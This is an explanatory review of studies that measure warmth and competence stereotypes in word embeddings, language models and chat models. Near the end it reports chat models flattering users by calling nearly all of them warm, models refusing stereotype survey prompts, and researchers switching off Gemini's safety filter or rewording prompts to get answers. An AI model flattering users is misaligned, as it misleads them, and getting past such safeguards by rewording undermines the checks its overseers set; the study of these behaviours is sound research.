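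Sentence embeddings handle negation better than averaged word vectors. Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words gave the right result for 90.2 percent of the "always" sentences but only 9.8 percent of the matching "never" sentences. The two figures add up to 100 because "never" barely moved the average, so nearly every sentence kept its original sign. Sentence embeddings from a version of RoBERTa, a language model, gave the right result for 95.0 percent of the "always" sentences and 95.3 percent of the "never" sentences.

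Fraser and colleagues also noticed that their warmth and competence directions weren't independent, and tried to fix this with sentences containing two adjectives. One new axis ran from "stupid and cruel" to "smart and friendly", and the other separated smart and cruel from stupid and friendly. They then rotated the results by 45 degrees to recover warmth and competence. The new axes should be closer to perpendicular, because the sum and difference of two equally long vectors are always perpendicular.

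However, this doesn't remove the choice between coordinates and dot products. If a sentence vector were the sum of its words' vectors, the rotated coordinates would equal the old ones multiplied by a constant, and no sentence would change quadrant. Any gain therefore has to come from how a language model combines two adjectives. On new sentences with two adjectives, the share placed in the correct quadrant rose from 73.9 to 81.6 percent for the version of RoBERTa that the researchers eventually chose, but fell from 64.4 to 57.8 percent for another version. Compressing the vectors to the ten dimensions most useful for predicting the labels then raised the chosen version's share to 84.4 percent.

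The 2022 paper also tested whether the method captures degrees of warmth and competence as well as their signs. The three researchers rated 235 seed adjectives by best-worst scaling, in which a rater looks at a few words at a time and picks the most and the least warm (or competent). They then compared their ranking with the model's scores for adjectives held out of its training sentences. The rank correlation was 0.87 for warmth and 0.86 for competence. Correlations between pairs of raters were 0.85 to 0.92 for warmth and 0.83 to 0.88 for competence, so the model's scores matched the human ratings about as well as the raters matched one another. Independent raters would have made the test more convincing, since these three built the method, but it is still the strongest evidence that such axes can rank adjectives properly.

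For groups, Fraser and colleagues used whole sentences from StereoSet, about 54 per group, again with the group's name removed. The method placed 82 percent of groups in the expected quadrant, while counting words from the stereotype dictionary placed only 45 percent there. Counting did worse partly because 63 percent of the sentences contained no competence word from the dictionary and 60 percent contained no warmth word. It also scored a sentence that called people "poorly educated" as competent, because the dictionary contains "educated".

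The rise from 67 to 82 percent may not come entirely from moving from words to sentences, because the two tests differ in other ways. The 2022 list has 22 groups and leaves out Ethiopians, Eritreans and Ghanaians. The expected answer for "researcher" also changed, from warm and competent in 2021, based on a survey about professors, to cold and competent in 2022, based on different surveys. The score for that word could therefore change even if a method placed researchers in the same spot both times.

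### Projecting the names of groups

Researchers have to use a group's name to find out what an embedding contains about that group. Before Fraser and colleagues built their axes, Kurdi, Mann and colleagues (2019) did this in *The relationship between implicit intergroup attitudes and beliefs*. According to a review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, they projected 20 groups, including unemployed people, professionals, Christians and Muslims, onto a warmth axis from "unfriendly" to "friendly" and a competence axis from "dumb" to "smart". The embedding was trained on 600 billion words and word fragments of online text.

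Across the 20 groups, warmth and competence were positively correlated. Kurdi and colleagues had taken the SCM to predict no correlation or a negative one, so they counted this against the theory. The embedding result is weak evidence by itself, because overlapping axes can produce a positive correlation even among random vectors. But the researchers found the same pattern in implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories and don't depend on any axis. A positive correlation is also not very surprising, given that the human ratings from 2002 had one too. It leaves open whether the embedding separates warmth from competence for groups at all, or mostly reflects whether people write good or bad things about them.

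In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of measure to words for AI, such as "artificial intelligence" and "robot". Using five static embeddings and two dictionaries, they compared each term's average cosine similarity to words at the high end of each dimension with its average similarity to words at the low end. With the dictionary by Nicolas and colleagues, the AI terms leaned towards competence by 0.29 standard deviations and towards warmth by 0.16. With the other dictionary, the figures were 0.61 and 0.09. The choice of terms may partly explain the competence result, since some contain "intelligence" or "intelligent", and "intelligent" is itself a competence word.

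The warmth result depended on the method. When Wang and colleagues tested 30 language models of the BERT family, which predict missing words in sentences, AI came out as cold. Combining the two methods showed no clear lean toward warm or cold. In a separate experiment, 99 Chinese participants associated AI with high warmth and high competence. This matches the static embedding result, although the embeddings came from English text.

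Wang and colleagues also placed demographic groups on the same dimensions by name. AI was closer to men than to women, and closer to young, rich and white people than to old, poor and non-white people. They measured closeness with four scores, one for each dimension in each dictionary. These scores probably share a general good-or-bad component, which an ordinary distance counts several times. The finding might therefore mean only that English text is more favourable to AI and the groups closer to it than to the other groups.

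The axes are also useful for debiasing. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) used them to reduce gender, race and age bias in an embedding, with results close to those from word lists made for each kind of bias.

### Historical embeddings

Researchers can train separate embeddings on text from different decades, which lets them track stereotypes of a group through periods when nobody ran SCM surveys. Charlesworth, Sanjeev and colleagues (2023) did this for 72 groups between 1900 and 2015 in *Identifying and Predicting Stereotype Change in Large Language Corpora*. They used text from Google Books, from a balanced collection of historical American English, and from *New York Times* articles published from 1990 onwards, with an undated collection of web text for comparison.

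They used group names only to find traits. For each group and decade, they took a list of 400 to 600 traits and picked the ten whose vectors were closest to those of the group's labels. They then scored each trait by its average cosine similarity to warm words minus its average similarity to cold words, did the same for competence, and averaged the scores over the ten traits. They recalculated the trait scores for each decade, so a word whose meaning had changed didn't keep its modern score.

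Using several labels for each group helps when a label has more than one sense or when labels change over time. The vector for "black" mixes the group with the colour, and when Charlesworth and colleagues looked up synonyms for the group, they had to remove words for night, dirt and other colours. "Schizophrenia" dates only from around 1910, so they added "dementia praecox" and "paranoia" for earlier text.

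Their axes may overlap more than necessary. They took the words for the warm and competent ends from the dictionary by Nicolas and colleagues, and kept those that were high on one dimension only. For the low ends, they excluded only words that were high on the other dimension, so a word that was low on both could help define both coldness and incompetence. Such words make the two axes more similar.

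The main finding was that the traits closest to a group changed a good deal over the century, while the underlying scores were more stable. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, give an example from a related study of 58 stigmatized groups. The traits closest to homeless people included "helpless", "heartless" and "disorderly" in 1900, and "helpless", "careless" and "cruel" in 1950, but the average positivity of the traits hardly moved, from −0.10 to −0.11. Some of this stability arises because an average of ten traits will usually change less than the list does. But the example also fits the idea that writers replaced old insults with new ones that were about equally negative.

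Scoring a group by its associated traits gives a somewhat different answer from measuring the group's name directly. In the 2023 study, Charlesworth and colleagues compared the two methods for positivity, using distances from the group's own vector to good and bad words as the direct measure. Across the 72 groups, the results correlated at 0.61 for average positivity and 0.46 for change over time. These correlations are respectable, but a group could still look favourable by one method and unfavourable by the other.

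The choice of text matters at least as much. For the 1990s, when all four collections overlap, a group's closest traits differed between collections about as much as they differed between successive decades within one collection. Latino and Aboriginal people were among the groups that varied most. A group's placement in a single embedding may therefore reflect the embedding's training text as much as any stereotype that English speakers share.

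## Reading the two dimensions from inside language models

A researcher can score a word in a static embedding just by looking up its vector. A language model adjusts each word's vector to fit the rest of the sentence through a series of steps called layers, so "cold" gets different vectors in "a cold reception" and "a cold morning". This could reduce the ambiguity that causes trouble for word lists, but researchers also have to choose which sentences to use and which layers to read.

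They can't rely on zero to divide high from low, either. A language model's vectors for different words often share a large component. Suppose this component has a warmth coordinate of −2, to which "trustworthy" adds 0.8 and "cruel" adds −0.9. The words then score −1.2 and −2.9, so both count as cold, even though they are in the right order and far apart. Subtracting their average (−2.05) gives 0.85 and −0.85, which have the correct signs.

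### Twelve models tested on single words

In a study first posted in November 2024, Schuster and colleagues applied the projection method of Fraser and colleagues to twelve models, from BERT (2018) to the Llama 3.2 family (2024). They had one of these models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write up to five sentences for each word in the stereotype dictionary, without names or gendered pronouns. For seed words, the instructions included a definition so that the sentences used the right sense. They then averaged each word's vectors over its sentences and all the layers, and used the seed words to define the axes.

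They then ran the same test as Fraser and colleagues, checking the sign of each word that Nicolas and colleagues had added to the seeds. The table shows the scores for eight of the models, along with the score for giving every word the same label, calculated from the lengths of the lists.

| Model (year of release) | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (2024) | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (2024) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
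| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| BERT (2018) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2B (2024) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Neo-125M (2021) | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| *Every word cold / every word competent* | *0.66* | *0.67* |

The best model did about as well as the best static embedding, which scored 0.85 and 0.86 on a slightly different list, so reading words in context didn't improve the results on this test. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better either. BERT matched or beat Llama-3-8B, which is many times its size.

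The scores at the bottom of the table probably reflect a misplaced zero point rather than partial success. Gemma-2B and GPT-2 have the scores that a method would get by calling every word cold and competent. GPT-Neo's 0.33 for competence is what a method would get by calling every word incompetent. When Schuster and colleagues subtracted the mean from GPT-Neo's values, its accuracy rose to 0.76 for warmth and 0.71 for competence. GPT-2 and the Gemma models gained up to ten percentage points per dimension. These models did distinguish warm words from cold ones, but around a midpoint other than zero.

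Centring has a drawback when the aim is to place social groups, because the dividing line depends on what researchers choose to average over. Schuster and colleagues noticed in preliminary work that names and pronouns had different average positions on the dimensions, so they standardised names and gendered words separately. Their results therefore show which names are warmer than others, but not which quadrant any name belongs in.

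The choice of sentences had little effect on Llama-3-8B but a large effect on some other models. GPT-2 did much worse with sentences from Reddit than with generated ones, and BERT did markedly worse when given each word alone. Gemma-2B's accuracy varied a lot from layer to layer, though part of this may again come from using zero as the cutoff. In general, warmth and competence could be read from layers throughout the networks.

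### Names as stand-ins for groups

To look for gender stereotypes, Schuster and colleagues put 100 female and 100 male names, drawn from the most popular American names of the last century, in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary". Female names scored higher on warmth in all twelve models. Male names scored higher on competence in every model except GPT-Neo, where female names scored higher, and OLMo, where the difference wasn't significant. This pattern agrees with the 2002 survey, in which the cluster containing men was more competent and less warm than the cluster containing women.

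The competence result may be partly due to the formula. Schuster and colleagues used coordinates instead of dot products, so a difference in warmth can create an opposite difference in competence. Suppose the two axes have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. If female and male names score equally on competence by dot products, but female names score one unit higher on warmth, the competence coordinate of female names will be 0.94 units lower. The size of the effect depends on how much the axes overlap in each model.

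Results for gendered words were weaker, perhaps because there were only nine words for each gender. All four Llama 3 models showed a significant difference in warmth, but not in competence. The researchers also projected five terms for nonbinary and transgender people. These scored lower on warmth than the average of the male and female words in all the Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo models, but showed no trend in competence.

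The coldness of the nonbinary and transgender terms fits the survey by Ostrow and Lopez, in which participants chose the most negative words for nonbinary people. But the comparison in the embeddings isn't quite fair, because ten of the 18 male and female words are family words, such as "mother" and "grandfather", which may be warm for reasons unrelated to gender. Five terms are also too few for a statistical test, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge.

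Names avoid the problem with family words and still carry information about groups. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that BERT's vectors for names cluster by race and gender, and that a simple classifier could predict the gender of 86 percent of names it hadn't seen. But a name also suggests an age and a social class, so a difference between two sets of names may not come from the characteristic the researcher is studying.

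In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) used names to compare ethnic groups in BERT. They collected Reddit sentences containing the names and frequent words from the stereotype dictionary. They scored each name by cosine similarity, as in the studies of static embeddings. The effect size is the difference between two name groups' scores, divided by the standard deviation. They repeated the calculation with different sentences and combined the results so that the effect size wouldn't depend on a few odd contexts.

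| Names compared | Warmth | Competence | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White over Black | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| White male over Mexican American female | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Names typical of White Americans were closer to both warmth and competence than names typical of Black Americans. Ungless and colleagues conclude that the SCM holds for contextual embeddings, partly because warmth and competence gave larger effects than a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. That conclusion seems too strong, because a general preference for one group would also produce a difference in the same direction on both dimensions. They assumed from the start that the minority group would be associated with coldness and incompetence, and they didn't test any group that people rate high on one dimension and low on the other, such as elderly or rich people.

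They also fine-tuned BERT (trained it a little further) to make the vectors for group names perpendicular to those for warmth and competence words, while keeping other vectors close to their original values. The effects for White and Black names fell to −0.12 and −0.18, even though the test used different names from the fine-tuning. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes another method that reduces bias along warmth and competence directions in BERT. But a smaller effect inside a model may not mean fairer output, because, as Ungless and colleagues note, measures of this kind often correlate poorly with bias in applications.

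### Asking how likely a trait word is

Instead of drawing axes, researchers can use the probabilities that a language model already computes for each possible word. BERT and its successor RoBERTa (2019) are masked models, trained to fill in blanks. Given "Nurses are ___", such a model assigns a probability to "warm", "cold" and every other word in its vocabulary.

A raw probability mostly reflects how common a word is. Researchers therefore divide it by the word's probability when the group is blank too, and take the logarithm:

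log [ P(trait | "Nurses are ___") / P(trait | "___ are ___") ]

If "warm" had a probability of 0.002 after "Nurses are" and 0.0005 with the group hidden, the score would be log 4, or about 1.39. A negative score would mean that mentioning nurses made "warm" less likely.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, compared this ratio with their own sensitivity test, which measures how much a model would have to change to alter its prediction. They reasoned that some low probabilities are easier to change than others. A model may give "competent" a low probability for blind people only because its training data contains little about them, in which case a few more examples could change the prediction.

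The last step of a masked language model multiplies an internal vector **h** by a matrix A to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. The test finds the matrix A′ closest to A for which the trait word scores at least 1 higher than every other word. It then compares the distance between A and A′ with the distance needed when the group is left blank. The smaller the change, the stronger the association between the group and the trait.

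Cao and colleagues used 16 pairs of opposite traits from the ABC model. Six concern agency (such as "powerless" and "powerful"), four concern beliefs ("conservative" and "liberal") and six concern communion ("cold" and "warm"). A group's score on a pair is its score for one word minus its score for the other. The study tests warmth better than competence, because agency here means status and none of the pairs measures skill or intelligence.

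The human benchmark came from an online survey in which participants moved sliders from 0 to 100 to show how American society viewed each of 25 groups. Cao and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 247 participants for failing attention or consistency checks, which left 133 people and 20 sets of ratings per group.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

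| Measure | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity test | 0.199 | 0.116 |
| Probability ratio, corrected for words split into pieces | 0.175 | 0.015 |
| Probability ratio, original | 0.169 | 0.094 |
| Cosine similarity between contextual vectors | 0.019 | 0.111 |

Cao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, though a tau of 0.199 means that, if there are no ties, RoBERTa and people ordered only about 60 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance. On each group's three strongest traits in either direction, RoBERTa agreed with people about 65 percent of the time.

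Even these figures are slightly inflated. The researchers chose the sentence templates whose results agreed best with people's ratings of four groups, then included those groups in the main test. Without those four groups, the best result falls from 0.199 to 0.174. RoBERTa did best with "That [group] is [trait]", while BERT did best with "All [group] are [trait]" and "[Group] should be [trait]", although a sentence about what a group should be doesn't describe the group.

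Agreement varied widely between groups. With the sensitivity test, RoBERTa's tau was 0.70 for elderly people but slightly below zero for Mormons and White people. Writers often don't mention that someone is White, so text containing the word "White" may reflect the stereotype poorly, which could explain the low score for White people. Cao and colleagues raise a similar concern about "men", which people may take to mean straight White men.

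They also tested combinations of groups, because stereotypes of Black women, for instance, aren't just the sum of stereotypes of Black people and of women. They picked out the traits that RoBERTa associated more strongly with a combination than with either group alone, then checked them against an earlier human study of race and gender. The human study included 83 percent of these traits, but random guessing would have reached 72 percent. A model that blends two labels this way may miss a distinction like the one in the 2002 surveys between Black professionals and poor Black people.

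### Disability and mental illness

In *Applying the Stereotype Content Model to assess disability bias*, Herold, Waller and Kushalnagar (2022) used the probability ratio to study disability bias in BERT. They usually hid the group instead of the trait. For example, in "A ___ person is eligible", they measured how much "eligible" raised or lowered the probability of "deaf". They did this with 1,256 adjectives from the stereotype dictionary and compared "deaf" with "hearing", "blind" with "sighted", and "disabled" with "abled".

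BERT associated words for being moral, sociable, able and independent more strongly with the nondisabled term in each pair. The gap was generally smaller for negative words, and it disappeared for words about being unable. BERT therefore associated disabled people less with both competence and warmth than nondisabled people. The SCM predicts the result for competence, but human surveys place disabled people in the warm but incompetent quadrant.

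This mismatch is hard to interpret because the comparison terms are unusual. People seldom describe anyone as "sighted", and "hearing" is mostly a noun or a verb. BERT doesn't have "abled" as a single word, so Herold and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of "able" and "ed". They did find the same pattern whether the sentence said "a deaf person" or "a person who is deaf", though the strength of the associations changed.

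When they hid the trait instead of the group, BERT favoured the nondisabled term about equally for every list, including the lists of immoral and dependent words, so nothing specific to warmth or competence remained. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another, the two ratios would be equal, because P(group | trait)/P(group) equals P(trait | group)/P(trait) by Bayes' theorem. BERT's probabilities needn't be consistent, so the stereotype a researcher finds with this approach can depend on which word is hidden.

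Researchers have since studied disability stereotypes in image generators too. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) scores generated pictures of disabled people for warmth and competence. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to compare the pictures with descriptions of warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence.

Mina, Falcão and Gonzalez-Agirre (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Intrinsic Stigma in Masked Language Models*, studied mental illness with two specialised RoBERTa-type models, one trained on English Reddit posts about mental health and the other on Spanish medical text. They turned a psychological questionnaire about stigma into sentences such as "I would feel aggravated by a woman who has ___" and compared the models' scores for mental and physical illnesses in the blank.

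Overall, both models gave mental illnesses higher scores. In the Reddit model, this held for eight of the nine kinds of statement, including statements about wanting to help. Mina and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as stigma, but a model trained on forums about depression and anxiety might fill almost any blank with a mental illness. The ratio above would correct for this, but their scores don't. The Spanish model gives somewhat better evidence because its results varied more by kind of statement. Mental illnesses scored higher in statements about avoidance, blame, coercion and segregation, but lower in those about anger, danger, help and pity.

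Mina and colleagues measured warmth and competence only afterwards. They used Fraser and colleagues' sentence method to score text that one of the models had learned from and text similar to the other's training data. Sentences mentioning physical illnesses tended to be warmer. This may help explain the models' answers, but the scores place the text on the two dimensions, not the models' own representations of people with an illness.

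### Impressions of the person writing

The studies described so far start from the name of a group or a person. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) examined whether a chat model's internal vectors contain an impression of the user formed only from how the user writes. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, all released in 2024.

The researchers first asked each model, after a message from a user, whether its impression of that user was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. Llama-3.2-1B answered "warm" every time, and the other two models did so at least 96 percent of the time, so the answers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When the question was about "the author of the following text" instead of "me", accuracy rose to 62–81 percent for warmth and 60–65 percent for competence. The original wording had apparently led the models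 to flatter the user.

Deas and McKeown needed messages with known labels to read the impressions directly, so they had each model write them. They combined 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits from the stereotype dictionary into descriptions such as "friendly and meticulous", and asked for messages such a user might send to a chatbot. This gave about 275,000 messages per model. Four language researchers judged a sample in pairs and mostly agreed with the intended labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence).

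The researchers then fed the messages back into the model that had written them, recorded the activity in each layer, and trained linear probes on it. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Like the axes above, it uses a direction to separate warm from cold, but it learns the direction and the cutoff from labelled examples, so it doesn't depend on where zero lies. At their best layers, the probes were right about 80 to 90 percent of the time for warmth and 75 to 85 percent for competence. Accuracy peaked around or before the middle layer.

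The probes did better than the models' own answers, but they had the advantage of training on labelled examples. They also beat a fairer baseline, a classifier that uses only which words each message contains, in most layers. However, a model wrote the messages to imitate people with traits such as laziness or unkindness. One message, from a supposedly caring but unintelligent user, included "i dont no alot bout computors", which is easier to classify than most real messages.

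Deas and McKeown therefore applied the probes to 2,000 real first messages from users. Messages that the probes scored as warmer and more competent received replies that a much larger model judged to be better. In the researchers' regression, a message scored as certainly competent was associated with about 50 to 70 percent fewer hedging words in the reply than one scored as certainly incompetent. The impression of competence may not have caused this difference, since a confused question is also harder to answer.

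An impression of a user is based on something that person wrote, so it can be accurate. Someone who sends an insulting message may really be unfriendly. A stereotype, by contrast, attributes traits to people because of their group, before they have done anything. The probes could therefore work perfectly in a model that associated no traits with rich or elderly people, so we can't infer from their accuracy whether a model places groups in the same quadrants as people do.

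A model's impression of a user can reflect group stereotypes when the user's writing suggests a group. Deas and McKeown compared tweets in African American Language, the variety of English associated with many Black Americans, with tweets in the variety associated with White Americans. In Llama-3.1-8B, the more a tweet resembled African American Language, the lower the probes scored its writer on competence (a correlation of −0.52) and warmth (−0.32). The gap remained when the researchers compared versions of the same texts in both varieties, although it was much clearer for competence. Some of the gap may come from how they trained the probes, because the messages written for "incompetent" users were full of slang and informal spelling, some of which also occurs in African American Language. But the models wrote those messages, so they already associated informal writing with incompetence.

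## Asking chat models to rate social groups

The simplest way to find out where a chat model places a social group is to ask it. The model can answer the same questions the Massachusetts students answered, on the same scale from 1 to 5, so researchers don't need an axis or a list of seed words. The wording of the question matters a lot, because it determines what a score of 2 for competence means.

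### Turning a survey question into a prompt

Jeoung and colleagues stayed close to the 2002 survey. In their basic rating prompt, they asked how far one trait, such as "competent" or "sincere", applies to one group "as viewed by society". As in the original questionnaire, they ruled out personal beliefs and used a scale from 1 to 5, but they also asked for the reasons in three keywords.

The words "as viewed by society" make the answers comparable with the human benchmark. They may also make a model more willing to answer, since it can give a group a low score without presenting that as its own opinion. But they turn the question into one about public opinion, so a low score for welfare recipients doesn't prove that the model is prejudiced. A sociologist who believes that welfare recipients are capable can still report that many Americans disagree. High scores for every group wouldn't show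 that the model is fair either, because they would misreport public opinion.

Researchers can ask for the model's own judgement instead. The answers can be merely polite, as when the models in Deas and McKeown's study called nearly every user warm. This approach has worked better with descriptions of invented people. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had several models judge how socially attractive such people were, from profiles built on ten psychological and relational characteristics. Some models gave higher scores overall than others, but they largely agreed on the order of the profiles, and 198 human participants ordered six of them similarly. However, these profiles describe what a person is like, so a model can agree with people without using a group stereotype.

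The basic prompt by Jeoung and colleagues uses eight competence traits and seven warmth traits. Three of these 15 traits ("competitive", "independent" and "tolerant") were not in the study that supplied the human benchmark, so the models and the students answered slightly different questionnaires.

All the traits are also positive, as in the original survey. Researchers using chat models have little choice about this, because Ostrow and Lopez found in pilot tests that models generally refused to rate groups on negative traits. Researchers therefore have to treat a low score for "friendly" as a high score for "hostile", although a group might get a low score just because it has no particular reputation for friendliness.

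The request for reasons comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, often improving its answers to reasoning problems. But the basic prompt asks for the reasons after the rating, so they can't have influenced it. A longer prompt by Jeoung and colleagues fixes this by asking for five keywords and the reasons for them before requesting ratings on twelve traits. However, the model writes the twelve scores in a row with the earlier ones in its context, so it may make the later ones consistent with them.

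The reasons a model gives can at least show which question it answered. When the researchers asked how economically successful nurses were in the eyes of society, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, cited a median salary of $75,330 and official forecasts of demand for nurses. These facts about nurses reveal little about how people see them.

To test how much the prompt's wording mattered, the researchers removed the chain-of-thought request, the instructions, or both. The standard deviation of a group's ratings across prompts averaged about 9 percent of their mean, or about 0.28 points for a mean of 3. The researchers describe the ratings as highly consistent, and this variation is small compared with the gap of about two points between the competence ratings of rich and homeless people. But it is much larger than the 0.05 points by which the "cold" cluster on the human map falls below average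 in warmth.

### Why researchers repeat the question

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 3 one time and a 4 the next. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT rated faces twice. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 when people repeated the task. If ratings of groups were this noisy, averaging ten runs would raise the reliability to about 0.95, by the formula used for Cronbach's alpha.

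Ten runs cannot stand in for ten respondents, because variation between runs reflects randomness in one model's output rather than disagreement among people. A model can also be consistently wrong, which more runs would not reveal. In the study by Jeoung and colleagues, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave housewives the maximum score of 5 for wealth in every run, perhaps because it had learned more from reality television than from descriptions of ordinary housewives.

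### Three models and the human map

Jeoung and colleagues carried out the first broad test of this kind in 2023, on Bard, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5. They combined ten runs for each model and sorted the groups into five clusters, the number Fiske and colleagues had found. The table gives each group the average competence and warmth of its cluster, so groups in the same cluster have the same scores.

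| Group | People | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people | 4.29, 3.23 | 4.09, 3.33 | 3.86, 3.08 | 3.97, 2.36 |
| Asians | 4.29, 3.23 | 4.00, 3.92 | 3.86, 3.08 | 3.97, 2.36 |
| Men | 4.29, 3.23 | 3.02, 3.33 | 3.02, 2.88 | 3.97, 2.36 |
| Middle-class people | 3.78, 3.79 | 4.00, 3.92 | 3.94, 3.98 | 3.94, 3.74 |
| Women | 3.78, 3.79 | 4.00, 3.92 | 3.03, 3.73 | 3.94, 3.74 |
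| Elderly people | 2.28, 3.73 | 3.35, 3.66 | 3.03, 3.73 | 3.49, 4.18 |
| Disabled people | 2.28, 3.73 | 3.02, 3.33 | 2.22, 2.68 | 3.49, 4.18 |
| Homeless people | 1.97, 2.42 | 2.51, 2.64 | 2.22, 2.68 | 2.08, 2.68 |

The models matched human ratings well at the extremes. All three placed homeless people in their lowest cluster and middle-class people in a cluster high on both dimensions. They also partly reproduced the mixed stereotypes, rating rich people as more competent than warm and elderly people as more warm than competent. But they reproduced the warmth in the stereotype of elderly people much better than the incompetence. The clusters containing elderly people had competence scores of 3.03 to 3.49, far above the human figure of 2.28.

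The placement of disabled people varied most. Bard put them in a warm cluster, but GPT-3.5 grouped them with homeless people, poor people and welfare recipients. GPT-3.5's competence score for this cluster was close to the human score for disabled people, but its warmth score was more than a point lower. GPT-3.5 therefore did not reproduce the warm half of the stereotype, much like BERT in the study by Herold and colleagues. The cluster also included Black people and Native Americans, whom the students had placed in the middle of the map.

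Jeoung and colleagues don't report a correlation between the models' ratings of the groups and the human ones, but their cluster averages allow a rough check of whether the quadrants match. The check assumes that each group's ratings equal its cluster's average, and that the line between high and low is the average for all the groups a model rated. With the seven groups in the middle of the human map left out, Bard placed 13 of 15 groups in the same quadrant as people did, text-davinci-003 placed 9 of 17, and GPT-3.5 placed 6 of 17.

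GPT-3.5's result is fragile because its cluster of Asians, Jews, rich people and White people was only about 0.02 points above its average warmth. If the cluster had fallen just below the average, the score would have been 8 of 17. Bard's result depends less on such a small gap. Its competent-but-cold cluster contained the same six groups as the human one, though the survey is famous enough that Bard may have learned the published results. Its two mismatches were elderly and disabled people, whose cluster was slightly above Bard's average competence.

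These placements also changed with the set-up. The researchers repeated the ratings with the longer prompt and nearly 100 groups, including nurses, hackers, vegans and Republicans. In Bard's ratings, the cluster that included elderly people now scored about the same on competence (3.55) as on warmth (3.51). The prompt, the traits and the other groups had all changed, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

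Jeoung and colleagues also asked the models about emotions and behaviour. In all three models, the low cluster had the highest average scores for pity and contempt, and the cluster high on both dimensions had the highest for admiration. The 2002 survey found a similar pattern, including the unexpected pity for the low cluster. The models also gave the admired cluster the highest scores for active help.

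Groups that a model rated as more competent also scored higher for passive cooperation, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.81. The researchers say this differs from human findings, for which they list a correlation of −0.77. That figure is probably a misprint, since the theory says people cooperate passively with groups they admire or envy, both of which they see as competent. But warmth had fairly similar correlations with passive cooperation (0.54 to 0.66), so the models' answers may partly reflect how favourably they rate a group overall.

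### Gender and sexuality

The human benchmark from 2002 includes few groups defined by gender or sexuality, so Ostrow and Lopez collected their own human data. In summer 2024, they surveyed 97 fluent English speakers, nearly four-fifths of them aged 35 or younger, about women, men, gay men, lesbians, and bisexual, heterosexual and nonbinary people. People and models answered similar questions at about the same time, which is an advantage over comparing a new model with a survey from two decades earlier. But the prompts asked how "society" saw each group without naming a country, so respondents and models may have had different societies in mind.

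The people rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. Heterosexual people scored high on both, nonbinary people scored low on both, and the other three groups fell in between.

The researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2, three chat models in wide use at the time. The main rating prompt covered 22 traits and seven groups, with ten runs for each pair of trait and group, or 1,540 requests per model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 produced a pattern much like the human one. Both rated women warmest, men most competent and heterosexual people high on both dimensions, and both gave nonbinary people the lowest competence and fairly low warmth.

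Gemini also put women and men at opposite ends, but the groups it rated as more competent tended to get lower warmth scores. This pattern fits the stereotypes of women and men reasonably well, but it fits poorly for heterosexual people, whom the survey respondents rated high on both dimensions, and for nonbinary people, whom they rated low on both. A model with this pattern can order the groups sensibly on one dimension and still misplace the groups that people most clearly accept or reject.

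Seven groups are also few for a rank correlation. If a model ranked last the group that people ranked first, but kept the other six in the same order as people did, rho would drop from 1 to 0.25. The strong agreement on competence and moderate agreement on warmth could therefore depend on the position of one or two groups.

Ostrow and Lopez also used a selection task, in which a respondent picks the single term that best describes a group. This keeps models from scoring everything highly, because choosing "kind" means not choosing "capable". GPT-3.5's choices were somewhat similar to people's. Gemini chose mostly warmth terms for some groups and mostly competence terms for others, in line with its ratings. The groups for which it chose mostly competence terms were men, heterosexual people and lesbians, the three that people had rated most competent.

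In the selection task, people chose from 20 terms, half of them negative, such as "cold", while the models chose from positive terms only. People picked negative terms most often for nonbinary people, but the models had none to pick. The task therefore can't show whether the models share the most hostile part of the stereotype.

### Refusals and high scores

In pilot tests by Ostrow and Lopez, Gemini's safety filter blocked about a third of the prompts about stereotypes. They found almost no difference between Gemini's answers to the other prompts with the filter on and off, so they turned it off for the main experiment. That seems sensible, but the comparison couldn't include the blocked prompts, because Gemini gave no answers to them with the filter on.

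Gemini often refused the main rating prompt, so the researchers ran alternative wordings 20 times per group to get enough answers. Llama 2 refused the selection task so often that they left it out of those results, while GPT-3.5 never refused a survey question. Refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. A researcher can therefore often get an answer by changing the wording, but the results for different models may then come from different mixtures of prompts.

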